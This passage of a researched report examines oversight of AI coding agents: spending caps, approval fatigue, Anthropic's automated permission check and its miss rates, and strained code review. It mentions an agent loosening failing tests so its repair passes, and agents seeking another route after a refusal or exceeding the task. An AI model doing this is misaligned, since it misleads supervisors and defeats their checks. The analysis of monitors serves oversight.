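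A larger gap is that a cap on tokens doesn't count other charges, such as the operator's bill for rented servers in the DN42 case. Kelly acknowledges that even Waxell's own budget feature counts tokens and model costs but not cloud bills. A more reliable approach is to take away the agent's permission to create servers, or to use the cloud provider's limits on how many it can create. Both work immediately, without waiting for billing data. Office software can raise the same problem. To handle one request, an assistant might look up sales in a second program and open a support ticket in a third, and all three may charge for use.

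**A monthly cap per person** limits what a company can lose in a month, but an agent can still spend the full amount in one night. At the prices in the example, $1,500 pays for the input of about 100 runs of 200 steps, or for one very bad loop. An employee who reaches the cap on the 20th must also stop useful work. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports that the software company Domino Data Lab tries to avoid this by basing each person's budget on the value it expects from them and letting employees approve more for themselves. Self-approval lets them keep working, but it makes the cap more like an alert.

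A cap can also be too broad: if several agents share an account with one limit, a single agent that uses it up will stop them all. Kelly therefore argues for setting a limit on each run. Kelly's company sells software that can do this, but the argument applies to any product.

**Loop breakers** detect repetition, but some repetition is normal. In the study by Bai and colleagues, about half of the file views and edits by the less efficient models were repeats, even on tasks that every model solved. A breaker that counted these would stop many successful runs. A safer breaker would stop an agent only when the same call fails in the same way several times. This might have caught the ledger agent, but it would miss an agent that tries a slightly different hopeless fix each time.

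**A cheaper default model** helps with routine work. Domino's head of security told IT Brew that people use top models to write emails because providers tend to make their best model the default. After his expensive weekend, Jenkins started sending simple tasks to smaller models and had his assistant reply in short, blunt sentences. He guesses that the short replies cut token use by 70%, but the saving would be smaller for an agent that mostly rereads old text.

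A cheaper model can still cost more per finished task. In the example, input for a model at half the price that needs 200 steps would cost $7.14, compared with $4.16 for the better model, which needs 100. Companies therefore need to compare models by cost per completed task, including the money spent on failed attempts.

For the login fix, the programmer could combine several of these controls before going to lunch. She could set a cap of three times what similar runs have cost, have the software pause the agent when the same test command keeps failing in the same way, and give the agent no access to anything that can rent servers or buy services. A monthly limit would still cap her spending if she got any of these wrong. The evidence for combining controls comes more from incidents and practitioners' experience than from experiments.

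A survey by Cognizant (2026), a consulting and technology company, suggests that many large companies lack some of these controls. It questioned 250 senior managers of technology spending in the United States, Britain and India between 27 August and 5 September, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Loop breakers were the least common safeguard in the survey, used by 32%, and 46% had defined for most of their workflows when a person should step in.

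In the survey, 97% of respondents said their organisation had had an agent session go beyond its expected cost or activity. This is the survey's least informative figure, because identical runs often differ by a factor of two, so nearly any company that uses agents regularly could say the same. The 36% who reported a material effect on budgets or operations is more concerning, although respondents judged for themselves what was material. Cognizant benefits from high figures because it sells a product that it says makes AI costs predictable. It also found that 72% had gone over budget on AI, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove that runaway agents were the cause.

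### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Ramp, which makes expense-management software, found that companies' spending on AI had slowed in recent months while their token use kept growing. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that this was mostly because competition between the large AI companies had lowered prices. He doubts that people need to avoid the best models, since these are becoming so cheap. Even so, Ramp doesn't let its staff use frontier models for certain tasks that run in a loop overnight, such as compiling a daily news briefing.

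Other evidence suggests the opposite. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. This implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Ramp's finding is more recent, and the two may describe different periods. Total spending rises only if use grows faster than prices fall, and that can change from one quarter to the next.

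The research firm Gartner expects AI companies' cost of running very capable models to fall by 90% between 2025 and 2030, but it doesn't expect business customers to see the same saving. According to Angelo, Gartner's reasons are that agents need far more tokens per task and that providers won't pass on all of the reduction. Larger companies have already lost access to the discount on individual plans. Willison, who was on such plans with two providers, was paying each $100 a month for about $1,000 worth of tokens.

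The cost of a run grows faster than its length, so even after a 90% price cut, the money that bought 100 steps in the example would buy about 350, not 1,000, unless the software trimmed the context. Cheaper tokens also wouldn't reduce the cost of the time people spend reviewing the results. At a tenth of the price, the ledger agent would still have spent $5,000 in an hour and disrupted the same transactions.

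## Approving an agent's actions while it works

A spending limit doesn't prevent a cheap but harmful action, such as a short command that deletes a customer database. The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, which protects the database only if the supervisor reads the command and recognises the danger, perhaps after a hundred harmless prompts. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people notice rare events, and their results give some idea of how reliably supervisors will catch a dangerous command.

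### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for signs of German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer their watch went on, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why.

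Mackworth's Clock Test was a simpler version of the observers' task. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

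Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. This is called the vigilance decrement, a decline in how well people detect rare signals as they keep watching. In later studies with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

A break after the first half hour restored performance fully. Some participants also had to wait for a phone message, and their detection rose sharply when it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Telling others to expect more signals when an aircraft entered a danger zone made no difference. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) treats the phone call as an interruption and adds that feedback on performance also helped, while urging people to be especially attentive did not. If the same holds for permission prompts, a line asking the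 supervisor to read carefully won't help much.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. People on a long watch may become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, they may notice the skip but want to be surer before they report it, or they may have stopped looking. Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about the first two explanations. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that in some recent studies only greater reluctance to respond and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline. A supervisor could easily become more reluctant to respond, because after 200 harmless commands it is reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless and to refuse it only if it looks plainly wrong.

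### Watching while doing something else

Most people who answer permission prompts are also doing other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how doing other tasks affects monitoring. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They did the tracking by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

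For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures if its share was constant than if it changed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

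Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect automation-induced complacency, which means checking a machine less closely because it seems to work as usual, especially when other tasks compete for attention. An agent that has behaved the same way for weeks resembles the constant routine, and a supervisor with several other agents running resembles the busy pilot. The comparison is loose because the participants had to spot failures on a display and were not prompted for a decision.

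### How a prompt differs from a dial

A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, unlike a radar blip, which can vanish before anyone sees it. In vigilance experiments, people detect signals better when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds, so a prompt's duration should make it easier to notice than the signals on Mackworth's clock. The supervisor can also think for as long as they like before answering.

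A supervisor also has to answer every harmless prompt. Mackworth's participants did nothing when the pointer moved normally, but a supervisor has to click "approve" each time, and the click becomes a habit. This is more like the Sustained Attention to Response Task, a laboratory test that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, in which people respond to frequent ordinary items and must hold back when a rare target appears. People miss the target by responding to it like all the rest, rather than by failing to respond as Mackworth's participants did, and a supervisor with approval fatigue makes the same mistake.

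Even someone who reads a prompt may not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because the supervisor would have to open the script to see what it does.

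Finally, the supervisor wants the agent to keep working, because every prompt they study delays their own work. The radar observers, by contrast, gained nothing by missing a submarine.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous command when approving an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

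The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
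| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. The commands the check misjudged may also have been harder for people to judge, but six cases are too few to be sure.

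People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the number of prompts before the dangerous one was assigned at random. If it wasn't, the testers who got 50 or more prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

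Even if fatigue caused the whole fall in the catch rate, it explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People might read prompts more carefully when their own customers' database is at risk. The testers may also have been used to approving everything in their normal work, or may not have understood the command. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

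Anthropic was also justifying a product change that would replace most prompts with the automated check. It built the check to block the kinds of action it considers dangerous, so a test with such commands favors the check. A high catch rate is only useful if false alarms are rare, because software that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

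Willison is convinced that the check is better than constantly asking people, but he points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that a more realistic test would probably still find one, at least for people who click through prompts. It is much weaker evidence about people who read each prompt.

### What approval rates can show

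Anthropic has data from ordinary use, which avoids the problem of an artificial setting. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in an earlier post, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them, and one who approves everything without reading would approve 100%, so it is hard to tell them apart by approval rate. The rate also doesn't show why users refused the other 3%. They may have disliked the agent's approach without seeing any danger in it.

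The 39% figure shows that users of the same product often push back when the question is about what they want done. The difference between 3% and 39% does not mean that they read plans 13 times as carefully, because people can reasonably disagree with a plan's choices, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one.

People's settings are better evidence that prompts are a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Some 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. (As Anthropic's earlier data showed, auto-approval rises with experience.)

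In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involve actions that users had approved automatically. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

If a tired supervisor approves a command without reading it, the mistake affects one action, but clicking "don't ask again" extends it to every later command of that kind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A product that stopped asking about actions its user usually approves might therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

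### When asking more catches less

If every approval request uses up some attention, asking about harmless actions can make people miss dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off with a guard program that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a human reviewer decides the rest, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

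The reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and on C, the number they can do before they tire:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the share they catch by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, which he had labelled himself. He counted 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or an outright block. A dangerous action gets through if the guard fails to flag it for review or if the tired reviewer approves it. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

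| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action was worse than leaving out roughly the safest third. The percentages are high because Turan chose mostly hard cases, and real runs should contain a far smaller share of dangerous actions. He claims only that results peak somewhere short of asking about every action.

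This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan writes that it follows directly from his assumption that reviewers tire. Leaving out prompts helps only when the guard can tell which actions are likely to be harmless. If the guard chose actions to ask about at random, asking about more of them would always catch more harmful ones, since even tired reviewers catch a fifth of the harmful actions they see.

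An unsafe action can be hard to define, let alone detect. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, and their labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

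Anthropic's figures allow a similar calculation with catch rates from real people. Suppose a dangerous command comes up late in a long run. If the software has asked about everything, the supervisor has answered more than 50 prompts and has about a 5% chance of refusing the command. Now suppose that a filter lets routine actions through and asks only about those that it considers dangerous. If it flags 89% of dangerous commands, and a supervisor who has seen few prompts refuses 17% of those, the chance of stopping the command is

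0.89 × 0.17 ≈ 15%

so asking less triples the catch rate. On the same figures, even a filter that flagged only 30% of dangerous commands would do slightly better than asking about everything.

The calculation assumes that the filter flags as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's check blocked, and that it raises few enough false alarms to avoid tiring the supervisor. It also assumes that the supervisor refuses flagged commands as often as testers refused the planted ones early in a session. This last assumption is probably too pessimistic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 1,000 harmless actions would produce four prompts, so a single dangerous command among them would be one prompt in five instead of one in about 1,000. In vigilance experiments, people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common.

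However, this comparison uses the testers' worst rate. Across all sessions they refused 13.6%, only slightly below 15%, so the filter would help very little in a short run. Even 15% is poor, because out of 100 dangerous commands, the filter would flag 89 and the supervisor would then approve 74 of those. Software that blocked every command it flagged would have stopped all 89.

### The change to automated approval

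On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default to a blocking setting it calls auto mode. Users and administrators can still choose another setting. On 22 October, the company announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week on its individual and team plans. It promised to email administrators at large companies before changing their default.

Anthropic's earlier post explains that in auto mode, the agent can read files, search them and edit anything inside the project folder without a check. Reading changes nothing, and people can review the edits later through version control. A separate model judges all other actions except those that narrow rules already allow. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that this first decision would block. It reads the user's messages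 and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the run has no user to ask, it stops.

The slower second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 from real sessions at Anthropic. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite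 the code's history.

A person approving an agent's actions has an advantage because they know what they meant by their instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and says it is mainly for people who would otherwise turn the checks off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. An unrequested action about as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would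 be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. It sells the tokens that longer runs use, and it reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may be because the people who chose auto mode were already shipping more, and the extra pull requests all have to be reviewed by someone.

### What the supervisor no longer sees

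Every remedy for approval fatigue takes something out of the supervisor's sight. How much this matters depends on what they would have noticed.

The simplest is to ask less often. Standing rules can allow routine commands, and a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, can make many prompts unnecessary. Vigilance research supports this, since people detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Breaks help as well, so a supervisor could let prompts that aren't urgent wait and answer them together after a pause. (Teams can also rotate supervisors.)

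A supervisor who gets fewer approval prompts sees less of what the agent is doing, and may miss, for example, its third failed attempt to install the same package. People who approved every prompt without reading it lose little. A sandbox also needs maintenance because each new tool has to be configured, and work that needs the internet breaks the sandbox's isolation.

Approving a plan moves the decision to the start, when the supervisor is fresh and the question is in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of only asking about single actions along the way. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people would use the opportunity. But a supervisor who has approved a plan may not know what the agent then did. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond the task,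 and it tends to look for another route when someone refuses a request. A refusal may therefore stop only one way of doing something the supervisor objected to entirely.

Automated checks reduce awareness the most, because a run can finish without the supervisor seeing any of the agent's actions. They also encourage complacency because they are consistent: the check's catch rate stayed flat however long a session lasted. Someone who relies on it for months will probably look less closely at the few prompts that remain, though nobody has yet tested this with agents. A record of blocked actions would restore some awareness, because a supervisor could read it to learn what the agent had tried to do. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

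People can keep control of some decisions by listing a few actions that always need their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which studies people without a software background, groups permissions by everyday consequences: spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. These categories would be a good start for the list because a supervisor can understand them without knowing how to read a command. Wu and colleagues suggest that the approval prompt should preview what an action will change. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that such previews lead to closer review and better decisions as well as more confidence.

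For a few actions, asking the user for approval may not be enough. In auto mode, the check always blocks sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to switch the mode off or run the command by hand, which is much harder to do out of habit than clicking "approve".

Any list of actions that need approval will miss the ones nobody thought of beforehand. Teams are likely to add an action after every incident, and a list of 60 would bring back the stream of prompts it was supposed to replace.

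These remedies work better together than alone. In the login example, the programmer could approve a plan before lunch, leave the automated check on, and require her own consent for anything that deploys code or touches customer records. If the agent reached such a step, it would wait, and she would come back to one prompt instead of 80. But none of this would reveal that the agent had loosened the two failing tests. The test files are inside the project folder, so auto mode allows the edit without checking it. Auto mode is designed to leave such edits for her to find when she reviews the pull request.

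## Reviewing work that arrives faster than it can be read

The more carefully the programmer reads the pull request, the more likely she is to notice the two loosened tests. She has plenty of time to read it after a single lunchtime run, but a team whose agents work all day can receive more changes than it has time to read.

### Forty pull requests and six hours

Suppose agents submit 40 pull requests a day, each needs a 20-minute review, and the reviewers have 6 hours a day between them. Reviewing all 40 would take 800 minutes, but the reviewers have only 360, so they finish 18 and the other 22 join the queue each day. After two working weeks, 220 are waiting, and a new request waits about 12 working days for review. By then, other changes may have altered the same files, in which case an agent has to redo the work.

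The reviewers can avoid the queue by spending 9 minutes on each request. Short reviews are much harder to notice than a queue in the team's output figures, because those figures improve. The team merges 40 changes a day instead of 18, a person has approved every one, and nothing waits overnight. Few teams record how long a reviewer spent reading, and nobody can record what a longer review would have found.

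The harm from faster reviews appears later, as defects. Suppose one request in ten has a serious defect, and that a 20-minute review finds three quarters of these defects while a 9-minute review finds half. The team then merges 0.45 defective changes a day at the slower pace and 2 at the faster pace. That is more than four times as many, but their share of all merged changes only doubles, from 2.5% to 5%. The team also ships more than twice as many good changes at the faster pace, which may even make it the better choice for harmless work, but a team can end up at that pace without choosing it.

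### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company that faced this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a "2×" mandate, which gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, with the help of AI. The company did not limit how many tokens they could use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

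Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI tools. Their main estimate is that the tools increased output by a factor of 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting them with that of colleagues in the same months.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People commented on about 21% of requests, down from about 39%.

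Percentages alone don't show the full change, because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310, and the table applies the percentages to those two totals. The results are rough because they depend on the earlier percentages having held in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
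| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more requests than before, but the number that went through without any human review rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month and silently approved about twice as many as before. A reviewer can approve silently after reading carefully and finding no problems, but the median request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, so each one took more reading.

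A review queue formed at the company too. The slowest tenth of merged requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the growth, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times for all requests came back down in 2026 mainly because fewer of them went through this queue.

Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared requests to merge code made by the same author in the same month. Requests with the company's AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Human review decreased for both groups over the study period, and by the end about 90% of all requests were AI-written.

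Public code shows similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same share as before coding agents. For "fleet operators", developers who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects active throughout. Comments per line fell for all kinds of pull request, including those without traces of AI. In the open-source projects studied for *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these projects may never have had a second reviewer, so the figure is weak evidence about companies.

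### What flat revert rates can show

At the company with the mandate, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, declined slightly, and the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. If shallow reviews had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, reverts should have risen sharply, so He and colleagues reasonably take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

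It doesn't resolve the worry about review, though. Reviewers who approve without reading would also produce a high merge rate. To revert a change, someone has to notice the defect, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. With agents, repairing may often be quicker. If the team in the queue example reverted one in five of its defective changes, rushing its reviews would raise the revert rate from 0.5% to 1% of merged changes, which is easy to miss in monthly figures.

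Bug fixes at the company grew faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix requests as they would have without the tools, compared with 1.8 times as many requests overall. Without data from the issue tracker, He and colleagues can't say whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. They found that in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers made a fix in the same project more often than after other changes. But they also added features more often, by almost the same margin. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses defects that someone else fixed or that surfaced after two weeks.

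Some damage takes much longer than that to appear. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) describes technical debt, the later work that shortcuts in software make necessary. In its economic model, a company that neglects this debt performs better briefly, but the debt later outweighs the gain. Ten months of revert rates can't rule out the same outcome here, though the model doesn't establish that it happened.

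### Much more code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along, at what reaches users. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their estimates for those who adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at nearly every stage:

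| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work between stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, equal weights, code A and human effort H, output is

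(½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while people do the same amount of work raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling the human effort as well would double the output.

Review is only one of the human steps, and its share can't be isolated with these data. Someone also has to decide what to build and when it is ready, and one release may now contain more than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps in four large marketplaces attracted no more total use in their first three months than new apps did before, even though the number of new apps grew in most of the marketplaces.

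The two studies are compatible, since pull requests more than doubled in both. He et al. had no release records, so the company may have met its target without releasing anywhere near twice as much software.

### Two shortcuts

Reviewers who can't read everything look for a shorter substitute. Some of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code and relied on the agent's plan as an accurate account of its actions. Thirteen of the 17 developers had programmed for at least seven years, and most used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits at other companies may differ.

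The plan describes only what the agent was going to do, though a supervisor may be tempted to rely on it because it is short and in plain language, and because they may have corrected and approved it before the run. In the login example, the programmer could not have learned from an approved plan to repair the shop's password check that the agent would loosen the tests, because it did so only after its repair had failed. The summary at the end of a run is no safer to rely on, since the same agent writes it. She could not have relied on the passing tests either, since the agent had weakened them.

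Both shortcuts save a lot of time and usually give the right answer, which is why experienced people use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current products encourage these shortcuts by producing more intermediate steps and output than anyone can follow. It calls for products that slow people down at chosen points and help them regain an overview. It is a position paper and doesn't test whether such designs help people catch more errors.

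### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

A reviewer who has enough time and looks at the right file may also show automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as an AI's mistaken correction. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a reviewer merges a visible bug because the AI reviewer raised no objection.

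In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) treat cognitive surrender as broader than this, because the person following the AI also stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem you are still working on.

Three experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.) Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short and confident explanation.

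The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Counting the puzzles where they didn't open the chat, they followed a wrong answer in about 42% of the cases where one was available.

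Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong answers.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some only 30 seconds per puzzle. With the chatbot available, they solved 38.9% of the puzzles, compared with 51.9% for those with unlimited time. But people with unlimited time still followed about three quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers, and the time limit had no reliable effect on how well people told good advice from bad. If the same is true of code, giving reviewers back their 20 minutes won't be enough unless they use the time to check the agent's summary.

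The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chat, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted most of them. Shaw and Nave combined payment and feedback, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Code reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, because a defect they missed may surface weeks later or never.

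The experiments measured whether people followed the chatbot, which is weaker evidence about whether they stopped thinking, since someone might consider a confident explanation and find it convincing. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a tool that is usually right can be sensible, and the participants had little reason to expect a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They were solving short puzzles and weren't accountable for their answers afterwards. Programmers reviewing their own company's code may be more careful, but agents are right more often than this chatbot was, which gives reviewers more reason to stop checking.

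### Making the work fit the hours

The team in the queue example could try to reduce how much it has to read, spread its attention differently, have a machine do some of the reading, or slow down the agents. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. But their study doesn't compare remedies, so the case for each of these options rests mostly on reasoning.

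**Smaller changes** are easier to understand in one sitting and easier to undo. But splitting 40 requests that take 20 minutes each into 80 that take 10 leaves the same 800 minutes of reading. Splitting helps when it separates things that need different amounts of attention. If the agent had to submit test changes separately, the programmer would have found the loosened tests at once instead of among eleven files. Asking agents to write less code would reduce the reading time.

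**Review in proportion to risk** accepts that people won't read everything and decides in advance what they will read. The team could divide its 360 minutes like this:

| Kind of change | Requests reviewed | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, payments, customer data | 8 of 8 | 30 | 240 |
| Ordinary features | 10 of 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Low risk | 2 of 22, at random | 10 | 20 |

The riskiest changes now get more review time than before. This arrangement fails if someone puts a dangerous change in the low-risk group, so the sorting rule should depend on which files a change touches, not on the agent's description. Reviewers check the rule with the random sample, which covers 40 low-risk requests in a month of 20 working days. If 5% of such requests were defective and reviewers recognised every defect, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. At a defect rate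 of 1% it would be 33%, so a small sample can reveal a bad rule but will probably miss rare mistakes.

**A second model as reviewer** reads every line of every change without tiring. It is probably the only remedy that could keep up with any number of agents, and the company with the mandate relied on it more than on anything else. He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers. Anthropic estimates that its own would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which supports using one as an extra reader but not as the only one.

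AI reviewers also give people more to read. At the company with the mandate, they wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. A clean report from an AI reviewer may also encourage the errors of omission described above. Silent approvals increased as automated review spread, but the growing workload could explain this just as well. A team could have human reviewers write down their own judgment of high-risk changes before they see the AI's.

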